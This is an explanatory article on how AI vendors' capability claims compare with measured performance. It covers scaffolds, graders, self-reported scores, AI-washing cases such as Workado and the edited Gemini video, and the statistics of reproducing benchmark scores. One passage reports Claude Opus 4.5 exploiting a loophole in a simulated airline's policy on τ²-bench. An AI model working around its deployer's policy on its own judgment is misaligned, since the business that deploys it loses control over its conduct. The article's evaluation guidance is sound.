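# Marketed and Measured Capabilities of AI Products: Checking Claims and Testing Agents Before Release

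## Capability claims, measurements and the ways they come apart

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) make capability claims, which are public statements about what their products can do. A claim may be explicit, as when a developer publishes a score on a mathematics test, or implicit, as when a firm names its product an "assistant" or shows it booking a restaurant table in a video. Many claims are about benefits, such as the hours a customer will save. Some claims are based on a measurement of what is claimed, some on a measurement of something else, and some on no measurement. Occasionally a product can do more than anyone has claimed or measured.

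### Models, products and agents

Much of the confusion about capability claims is over whether they describe a model, a product or an agent. A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces text, images or computer commands. A product combines one or more models with an interface, standing instructions, filters, usage limits and a price. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to complete a task.

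Suppose an airline buys access to an AI laboratory's model and uses it as a booking assistant on its website. The laboratory has published the model's high score on written exam questions. Customers can infer very little from that score about whether the assistant will find them the right flight, because the exam didn't involve searching a timetable, using a payment page or helping a traveller who changes the date halfway through.

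The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that turns it into an agent by giving it prompts, tools, memory and retries. In the airline's case, the scaffold lets the model search the timetable, hold a seat and try again after an error. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

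In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured how much the scaffold affects a model's score by running five models on the same questions in three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a plain loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tool. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

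The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software defect spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The plain loop also had a different set of tools, so the experiment cannot separate the value of planning from the value of the tools. This matters less to a buyer, because the tools are part of the product. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this.

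### The parts of a test

Suppose the airline wants to check its assistant before launch. It writes two hundred customer requests, such as "the cheapest morning flight to Lisbon on Friday, aisle seat", then decides what the correct result is for each and how to award points. It now has a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI systems.

It also needs a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as correct. If the assistant books flights, the grader should check whether a reservation exists in the database. A careless grader would instead search the assistant's last message for the words "Your flight has been booked". Anthropic uses nearly the same example to distinguish what an agent reports from what has happened.

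Elicitation is the work of adjusting a model's prompts, tools and computing time to get its best performance in a test. For the booking assistant, this might mean rewriting its instructions until it stops confusing departure dates with return dates. Testers who skip this work still measure real performance, but the model may be capable of much more.

A self-reported score is a benchmark result measured and published by the developer of the system tested, as when the software firm that built the assistant runs the two hundred requests and prints "94% success" in its brochure. If a consumer association that neither built nor sells the assistant runs them instead, the result is an independent evaluation. It still matters who paid the association and what access it had, because a vendor could supply a specially tuned version.

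*Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from a group of evaluation researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, describes a self-reported score as "a claim, not an audited fact". That seems the right way to treat these scores, though they can still be accurate. In one well-studied case, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks itself, compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own results and found that most agreed closely.

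### Features that do not exist

A claim fails most plainly when the advertised feature does not exist. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, penalised two investment advisers over statements about AI. According to DW's *AI washing*, one had advertised an ability to spot coming trends before other investors, but lacked the AI and machine-learning capabilities it claimed. The other, Global Predictions, had wrongly called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Apple also advertised a feature that was not yet available, a more personal version of its assistant Siri, and then postponed it.

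In a subtler version, the product works, but not by the advertised means. The Axios article *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) described products sold as AI that actually relied on simple statistics or hidden people. Testing only the output might never expose the hidden people, since they may do the job well. Customers still have reasons to care who does the work, because human staff may read confidential documents and a service that depends on them costs more to expand than software does.

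Such marketing is usually called AI washing, which covers overstating either a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. The technology research firm Gartner (2017) used the term in a press release of July 18, 2017, and explained it by analogy with greenwashing, the exaggeration of a product's environmental merits. Accounts that say the AI Now Institute at New York University coined it in 2019, such as Quantum Zeitgeist's *What is AI washing?*, therefore give too late a date.

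### Numbers that do not hold for users

Customers may fail to reproduce a benchmark score even when the developer measured it honestly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how this can happen at each stage of producing a score. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real faults in public software projects, switching only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

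A model's measured score also depends on the company that hosts it. Epoch AI sent the same GPQA questions to several open models, which anyone may download and run, through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. Some enforced a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. One host did not receive the setting for how hard the model should reason, so "low", "medium" and "high" produced the same performance. For this experiment, Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which it normally avoids when it publishes scores. The results therefore show fairly well what each host's customers would have received, but are a poor measure of the models' ability.

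OpenAI and the firm Workado both published capability figures that led to public disputes. Epoch AI tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 model on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and its result did not match the score OpenAI had first announced. The Workado dispute concerned the accuracy it advertised for its detector of AI-written text.

It is harder to say how common the problem is. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Where more than one party had reported on the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 7.2% of cases. The share rose to 51.9% in a narrower comparison of 181 groups where different organisations had reported on the same metric. These differences make a score without its test conditions a weak basis for a purchase, although they do not show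 which party was wrong, and the threshold makes no allowance for chance variation between runs.

### Words wider than the test

A claim can fail even when anyone who repeats the test gets the same number and users do too, because the announcement may go well beyond what the test covered. If the airline's two hundred requests were all for single flights, a score of 94% is no evidence that the assistant "takes care of your whole trip".

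Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, find this pattern in how some developers use GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but largely fails to support the claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning ability. Nothing is wrong with the score itself, so running the same test again would not help. The doubt is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

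### Products that can do more than their tests show

People also draw broad conclusions from narrow tests when the results are bad. For example, a hospital team might test a small, cheap model with no tools and a one-line prompt, and find that it misses diagnoses. The team then writes in the summary of its paper that "AI" cannot diagnose patients.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the particular models tested. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the median paper's models trailed the best public model at the time of testing by 10.45 points, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers do not state when the testing took place, so the auditors had to estimate it. Among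 the 746 ranked papers that give a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the lag is real but its size is uncertain. The auditors also did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, some of which might have failed as well.

Even tests of the newest models can have an elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model can do and what a particular test brings out of it. Evaluators limit how many tokens (fragments of words) a model may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits by a factor of ten to a thousand for up to 12 models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, they raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. They also let models submit answers repeatedly.

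With larger budgets, scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and tests of computer hacking, but much less on others. Newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets. A test with a fixed small budget may therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than those of the last.

The higher scores are not a reliable forecast of how well the model will work for a customer, though. In one version of the experiment, the testers told the model after each attempt whether its answer was right. A programmer with good automated tests can give the model this feedback, but someone asking a medical question usually cannot, because they would have to know the answer already.

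A grader can also mark a success as a failure. In a τ²-bench task involving a simulated customer's flight problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the task as written. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user, but the airline, which would be buying the agent, might disagree.

Some firms also hide or play down their use of AI in their marketing. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of consumer reactions, found that people judged this more harshly than an honest statement that a firm uses no AI. Falsely claiming to use AI had no comparable effect. If these findings hold outside the study, consumers put little pressure on firms to stop exaggerating their use of AI.

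### Who makes the claims and who checks them

Laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google claim abilities for their models and choose which results to announce. Good scores help them win customers and investors. But as Salaudeen and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act uses benchmark performance to help sort models by risk, so a developer that expects a high score to bring extra duties has some reason not to test too hard.

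Many more firms sell products built on other companies' models, such as legal research tools, customer-service agents and investment advice. The underlying model's reputation helps them sell, and they are tempted to quote the laboratory's score even though they have changed the scaffold. Device makers sell phones and computers partly on AI features, sometimes including features due in a later software update. The buyer then bears the risk that the update never comes.

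The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* distinguishes two groups of research institutes that evaluate AI models. METR and Apollo Research carry out some safety evaluations in partnership with developers, while Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis benchmark released models. These institutes depend on their reputation for accuracy, which is a good incentive, but they also need access and money. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models through many hosts, provided the credits for part of Epoch AI's hosting experiment, though Epoch AI states that it kept full editorial control. The essay proposes non-profit auditors funded by a mix of companies, governments and private sources, with no single funder being indispensable.

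Government institutes have a different kind of leverage. Anthropic, for example, gave the UK AI Security Institute a version of its Mythos Preview model to evaluate. Such institutes want early knowledge of security risks and have less reason to find out whether an office assistant saves time. Academics gain publications from their evaluations, and the publication schedule helps explain why their results so often concern models that have since been replaced.

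Regulators step in when a claim may have misled buyers or investors, and a visible case helps them deter others. Competitors and litigators now also pursue exaggerated AI claims, according to *AI Washing and the Law* by Protzmann, an attorney at the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry. A competitor has the technical knowledge to spot a false claim and profits directly if it disappears.

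Together, these checkers leave most scores unconfirmed by a second party. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in their collection had scores from only one party, though that party was often an outsider rather than the developer. Scores from the developer alone were most common for agents (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%), which suggests that the abilities that firms advertise get less outside scrutiny. The public may also learn little about the outside evaluations that do take place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, often mention outside evaluators but give hardly any detail about their methods.

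Customers have the most to gain from knowing what an AI product can do, and they already have the tasks that matter to them, but they may not be allowed to test it. Ho, a Stanford law professor, and Martin, a graduate of Stanford's law school, describe a law school that licensed an AI platform under terms that prohibited it from carrying out any "test or review" of the system. The school had experts in AI governance on its faculty and a standing committee on AI. The deal would give the vendor a prestigious partner and a press release, and the school could present itself as forward-looking.

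## Turning an announcement into a testable claim

The brochure for the airline's booking assistant advertised "94% success". Nobody can check that claim yet because it is unclear what would make it false. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking three questions about any AI claim: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and does the test match the claim? The first question takes the most work, so it helps to break it into smaller steps.

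1. Copy the exact words, with the date and the place where they appeared. Companies edit their web pages, and paraphrases drift. If the firm wrote "success", the tester shouldn't write "accuracy".
2. Name the system and its version. This includes the model, the scaffold, the subscription tier and any settings that customers can change.
3. Describe the task as something an observer could see happen or fail to happen. "Handles bookings" might become "reserves a seat that fits the customer's request".
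4. Describe the population of cases, which means every case the claim covers. For the airline, this might be all the requests that customers type in an ordinary month, with their misspelt cities and changes of mind.
5. Pick the measure. "Success" could be the share of requests that end in a correct reservation, or the share of customers who never ask for a human.
6. Name the comparison. A success rate of 94% is good if call-centre staff manage 90%, and poor if the old web form manages 99%.
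7. List the conditions, such as the number of attempts, the time allowed and any help from people.
8. Mark every item that the company left out.

A claim with a missing item may still be true, and the buyer can ask the vendor for the missing detail. If the vendor won't answer, the tester can use what an ordinary customer would assume, and should record that the assumption is the tester's own. The brochure's two words might then become "Version 2 of the assistant, on default settings and without staff help, makes the correct reservation at the first attempt for at least 94% of the requests customers typed in March." The vendor may object that it never meant to promise this, which is useful for the buyer to know before signing a contract.

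Some claims are hard to take past the third step. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract. "This model can be used as a calculator" is a claim about a criterion, since anyone can check the sums, whereas "This model is intelligent" is a claim about a construct. To test the second claim, the tester has to choose observable tasks to represent intelligence and then defend that choice, which is the problem of construct validity.

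### Words that hide an item

An "up to" claim gives only the best result and hides how the others are spread. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its software saves "up to ten hours a week" if a single customer saved ten hours, however little the others saved. The median saving would be much more informative, as would the share of customers who saved at least an hour.

The term "expert-level" leaves unclear who the product was compared with. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on graduate exams. The humans could be everyone who sits the exam, only those who pass, or people who have practised the profession for twenty years and no longer remember much of the syllabus. It also matters whether they could look things up and how long they had. A tester who can't find out who the experts were should treat the claim as having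 no comparison.

The word "autonomous" leaves out the conditions under which an assistant works, especially how much human help it gets. The airline could call its assistant autonomous even if employees approve every payment and take over one conversation in ten. To test the claim, someone has to count how often a person chose, corrected, approved or finished something in a hundred bookings. A high count isn't always a fault, since many customers would want a person to approve a large payment. But the airline needs the count if it plans to reassign its call-centre staff.

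An edited demonstration can hide several conditions at once, and it often contains no explicit claim to copy down at the first step. The tester has to write down what a viewer would reasonably conclude. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to listen to a person and watch their hands in real time. A fair wording of the claim would be "Gemini follows live speech and video and answers without much delay". According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google confirmed that its staff had used still frames from the footage and typed their prompts. They had also sped up the responses.

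In one scene, the person squeezes a rubber duck, and Gemini identifies the duck's material from the squeak. The staff had shown the model a picture of the duck and then typed that it squeaks when squeezed. In another, Gemini tracks a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. The staff had told the model where the ball started and given it images representing the swaps.

The largest gap was in a scene with a world map. In the video, the person asks Gemini to come up with a game, and Gemini appears to invent one in which it gives clues to a country. The staff had actually described the game in their prompt, then supplied examples of a right and a wrong answer. Playing a game from instructions is easier than inventing one, so the edit changed the task as well as the conditions.

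Google had disclosed a good deal of this. The video's description mentioned the faster responses, and a blog post published at the same time explained how the staff had made the video. At a conference covered by Fortune (2023), Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's assistant and its chatbot Bard, said "The video is completely real". She added that all the prompts and responses were real and that Google had only shortened parts. This seems inconsistent with the map scene, where the spoken request differed from the typed one. The video was decent evidence that Gemini could interpret still images with some help from text, but it was no evidence that Gemini could respond to live speech and video, the apparent ability that made the demonstration so striking.

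The National Advertising Division later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responds to voice and video, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the video, so it no longer appears in search results (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024). People can still watch it alongside the blog post that explains it. The division did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

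### Workado's 98.3%

From September 2023 to August 2024, Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, charged $49 a month for unlimited use of its detector of AI-written text. Its website stated that the tool "can predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated". The account here and below comes from the complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States. Workado settled, so no court has tested the FTC's allegations.

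Workado's claim has fewer gaps than most. It specifies a product, a task and a measure, and the website listed the chatbots whose writing the tool could detect, including ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The likely population of cases is also fairly clear, because Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday prose, and told customers it had trained the tool on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The claim doesn't specify what kind of text produced the 98.3% figure.

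Workado advertised its detector with a result that students in Norway had obtained on academic text. The students had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on machine-generated academic writing, then put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado did not test the detector on marketing copy or on the output of the other chatbots it named.

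The students had also tested their model on other kinds of text and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-generated non-academic text was 74.5%, and it correctly detected AI-generated text only 53.2% of the time. These results were public, but customers would have needed to know whose model it was to find them.

These two percentages measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly. Suppose a customer submits 1,000 non-academic texts, half written by people and half by AI, and suppose both percentages come from the same test run, which the FTC does not state. The model catches 53.2% of the 500 AI texts, which is 266, and misses the other 234. An accuracy of 74.5% means it classifies 745 texts correctly in total. Subtracting the 266 AI texts leaves 479 human texts classified correctly, so the model wrongly flags about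 21 of the 500 human texts.

| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written texts | 266 | 234 | 500 |
| Human-written texts | 21 | 479 | 500 |
| Total | 287 | 713 | 1,000 |

At the advertised accuracy, the detector would make 17 mistakes in 1,000 texts. Here it makes 255, fifteen times as many, and most of them are AI-written texts that it passes as human. About 93% of the texts it flags are AI-written (266 of 287), but so are about a third of the texts it passes (234 of 713). A teacher using it would miss nearly half of the AI-written essays and have roughly a 4% chance of falsely accusing each honest student.

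That chance could well be higher, because the 74.5% was the model's best result. If its accuracy was only 70% in the run that produced the 53.2%, the number of wrongly flagged human texts would rise from 21 to 66.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If only 100 of the 1,000 texts came from AI, the same detector would catch 53 of them and wrongly flag about 38 of the 900 human texts. Its accuracy would rise to about 91.5% with no change to the software, yet about two in five of the texts it flagged would be human. An accuracy figure with no stated mix of cases is therefore close to useless to a school, where students may well have written most of the essays themselves.

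The FTC confused the two percentages in its press release on the proposed settlement, which gave 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". By the complaint's definition, 53% is the share of AI texts caught, and accuracy was as high as 74.5%. The press release also quoted an FTC official saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would catch about half of the AI texts, but it would also flag about 250 of the 500 human texts, while the product flagged 21. The complaint is more precise because it applies the coin comparison only to customers who want to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy.

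The slip makes the detector look worse than it was, but it doesn't justify Workado's claim, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%. The order the FTC later approved bars Workado from advertising its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

Copying out the exact words of the advertisement would have given another reason to doubt the claim. Workado boasted that its detector was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic", but every such flag is an error under the definition of accuracy.

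### "Wrong 86% of the time"

Claims that AI products fail need the same treatment. In September 2026 the startup Product.ai published a study of how well chatbots answer shopping questions. Product.ai's business is checking product claims against evidence, so it benefits if shoppers distrust chatbots. This is a reason to read its figures as closely as a developer's own benchmark scores.

The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes a test by Product.ai, which wrote 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen. Product.ai put each question five times to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 8,794 answers. It counted a conflict when answers contradicted each other on an easily checked detail. Repeatable conflicts occurred on 86% of all questions, 97% of direct comparisons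 between two products and 75% of simple factual questions.

Cawley (2026) reported this on the website Tech.co under the headline "Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time". The headline presents disagreement as error. It also suggests that 86% of answers were wrong, but Product.ai's figure is a share of questions, each of which drew about forty answers.

Chatbots can disagree on most questions even when most of their answers are correct. Suppose that each of the eight chatbot versions gives one steady answer to every question and is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. All eight would be right on about 27% of the questions (0.85⁸), and some disagreement would appear on the other 73%. This is only an illustration, because real chatbots share sources and make some of the same mistakes, and their answers contain many details that could conflict.

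Product.ai did measure correctness for prices. Of the 913 it could verify, 85% matched the current listed price. This is very hard to reconcile with a headline about chatbots being wrong 86% of the time, though it doesn't measure how often they were right overall, since an answer can include the right price and the wrong screen size.

The other 15% amount to about 137 wrong prices. The median error was $300, which could easily lead someone to buy the wrong laptop. Cawley adds that one in ten of the incorrect answers were wrong "by as much as $500". This presumably means at least $500, but the literal wording gives only a maximum.

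Chatbots can give different answers without any of them being wrong. BeSeenByAI, a company that helps businesses get their websites cited by chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for the prices of 136 brands whose websites showed none. The assistants gave different numbers for about two in five of the brands that could be compared. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that the company's researchers then checked all 38 conflicts by hand. In 17 of them, the assistants had quoted different plans or billing periods. Ten involved a wrong price for the right company, and six involved a different company with the same name. In four, the prices were practically identical, and one conflict was the researchers' own mistake.

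BeSeenByAI also has something to sell, ran the test only once, and chose websites where the price was hard to find, so its proportions can't be applied to Product.ai's laptops and mattresses. They do show why conflicts need a second check before anyone counts them as errors.

The headline's term "AI shopping assistants" also covers products that performed very differently. Product.ai found errors it classed as costly at a rate of 14% for paid Perplexity, 17% for paid ChatGPT and 54% for paid Gemini. Claude's rate was 44% in the free version and 21% in the paid one. These figures are more useful than the 86% to a shopper deciding whether to trust a particular chatbot.

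A testable version of the headline would be "In September 2026, 86% of 220 shopping questions drew contradictory answers from eight versions of four chatbots, and 85% of the 913 prices checked were right." This version still doesn't compare chatbots with shop staff, search engines and review sites, which also give wrong prices. A shopper choosing between these sources and a chatbot would need to know how often they do.

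### How developers choose the scores they advertise

The checklist deals with one claim at a time, but developers decide which claims to make, and a model can look strong on a few well-chosen tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied this selection in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, for a total of 231 different benchmarks.

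Of the benchmarks in the announcements, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. For most benchmarks, therefore, a buyer can't use the announcements to compare scores from two developers. The most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. The developers had also helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

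Even when two developers use the same benchmark, they may describe it differently. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it labelled it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. A reader who sees that one model leads in "reasoning" and another in "coding" could therefore be looking at results from the same test. The third step of the checklist guards against this by having the tester write down what the model had to do and ignore the heading above the score.

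Known faults in a benchmark seem to do little to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that directly conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in the announcements came after this report.

Readers can spot dropped benchmarks by comparing a new announcement with the developer's previous one and with those of its main rivals. The reason for an omission may be innocent, since developers drop old tests once nearly every model scores close to the maximum and the results no longer distinguish good models from better ones. But if rivals still report the benchmark and their scores still differ, readers have reason to ask the developer for the missing score.

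The study's figures are limited to public announcements. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the more technical documents that developers publish with a model, because they were studying what companies advertise to the general public. Two developers whose announcements share no benchmark may well report several of the same ones in their model cards, so a buyer who reads the cards could find it easier to compare models than the 63.2% suggests. The exclusion also helps explain why the researchers found no safety benchmark among the 231, since developers usually put those results in model cards.

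The data cover only 2025, and the set of popular tests changes quickly. One researcher assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the choices. The paper discloses that Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, one of the developers in the study.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks currently serve more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their figures on selection and labelling support this fairly well. They did not rerun any of the tests, so the study gives no reason to think that the advertised scores are wrong.

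## Checking whether a published score can be reproduced

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 85% on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version of GPQA that Epoch AI uses to check developers' figures. A buyer runs the same questions and gets 81%. Before accusing the developer of exaggeration, the buyer needs to know whether they both ran the test the same way and how much the score can vary from one run to the next.

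### Rerunning the test

The buyer should first identify which model produced the published score. One name can cover several dated versions and levels of reasoning effort, so the rerun must use the same version and setting.

Next, the set of tasks has to match. OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified results for its o3 and o4-mini models cover only 477 of the 500 problems, because of technical trouble with the other 23. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of those 23 the model would have solved.

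The next things to check are the prompt and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The required answer format can greatly affect the scores of weak models. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format.

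To reproduce an agent's score, the buyer also has to match the scaffold and its tools, the limits on tokens, time and attempts, and the memory and processing power of the machine the agent runs on.

The last choice is which provider hosts the model. Requests to a host sometimes fail, and the buyer should decide beforehand whether to retry them or count them as wrong. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded 38% on 290 mathematics problems, but ten were counted as wrong only because the connection had failed at least ten times. Correct answers to all ten would have raised the score to 41%.

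It helps to test the host on a known score first. Epoch AI wanted to keep its private problems off the servers of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so it ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another host, Fireworks. It first confirmed that the model did equally well on public benchmarks on both hosts. Fireworks still produced so many errors that Epoch AI settled for a random sample of 100 problems, which widened the error bar.

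### The error bar on a single score

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different average. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference.

To derive it, count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and let p be the probability of a right answer. The average count per question is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). For n independent questions the variances add up to np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

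standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 85% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 80% to 90%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

Running the same questions again helps less than one might expect. If a model always got the same 168 questions right and the same 30 wrong, sixteen runs would give identical scores, and the tester would learn nothing more about how the model would do on other questions. If the model instead had an 85% chance of getting each question right, sixteen runs would cut the error to a quarter of that for a single run. Real models fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, yet its standard error for GPT-5 is 2.2 points, not much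 below the 2.6 that the formula gives for a single run.

The buyer who got 81% used the same 198 questions as the published evaluation, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. Any chance difference between them comes from randomness in the model's answers, which is harder to estimate from a single published score. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same. A 4-point gap therefore gives the buyer no good reason to complain.

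### Eight developers' scores, checked

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the model's published GPQA Diamond score with the score Epoch AI had measured. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral had published none, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) | p-value |
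|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

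The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. A difference is conventionally called significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. Epoch AI also looked for signs that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and reporting the most common answer, but found none.

Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, which could be chance. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of the eight would be higher about one time in seven. The average excess is only 0.7 points.

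The comparison is good evidence against large inflation. If a developer had added 10 points to its score, a test with a standard error of 2.7 points would have detected it about 96% of the time. If the developer had added only 2 points, the test would have detected it about 11% of the time. Even if all eight developers had added 2 points, the chance of finding no significant result would have been more than one in three.

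The test makes real discrepancies harder to detect because Epoch AI's standard errors mostly reflect the choice of questions, which was the same for both sides. It also ignores random variation in the developer's own run, which makes false alarms more likely. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would address both problems, but the developer would have to publish its answers.

The comparison also covers just one model per developer, so it leaves out a clear mismatch from 2024. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI believes the two evaluations used different settings, but it could not find out which settings mattered because benchmark reports often omit the prompt and temperature.

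### How much the setup changes a score

Adding questions to a test reduces the standard error but not the effect of differences in setup. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted scores on this test by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which is far too much to be chance. A tester whose rerun of an agent test disagrees with the published score should probably check the scaffold first.

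Epoch AI recommends using a single plain scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. Adjusting the scaffold for each model makes the comparison less fair and risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

The programming interface that connects a scaffold to a model can also affect the score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the older standard one that most providers support. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies want customers to use their interfaces, so an independent test of these figures would be useful.

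The faults that Epoch AI found at hosting companies, such as truncated answers and ignored settings, were worse for new models. Hosts served GLM-4.6, a recent release, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Such bugs tend to disappear over the weeks after a release, but independent testers want to publish early, when an unfairly low score is most likely. The developer's own service would be a better reference, though testers may not trust it with private questions.

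The computer an agent runs on can also change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded this amount even briefly, while the official leaderboard's system enforced the limit less strictly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

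When resource limits were strictly enforced, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. At three times the recommended resources, such failures fell to 2.1%, but the model's score hardly changed because it would have failed most of the interrupted tasks anyway. Above that level, the extra resources began to help the agent solve problems. Without any limit, its score was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement.

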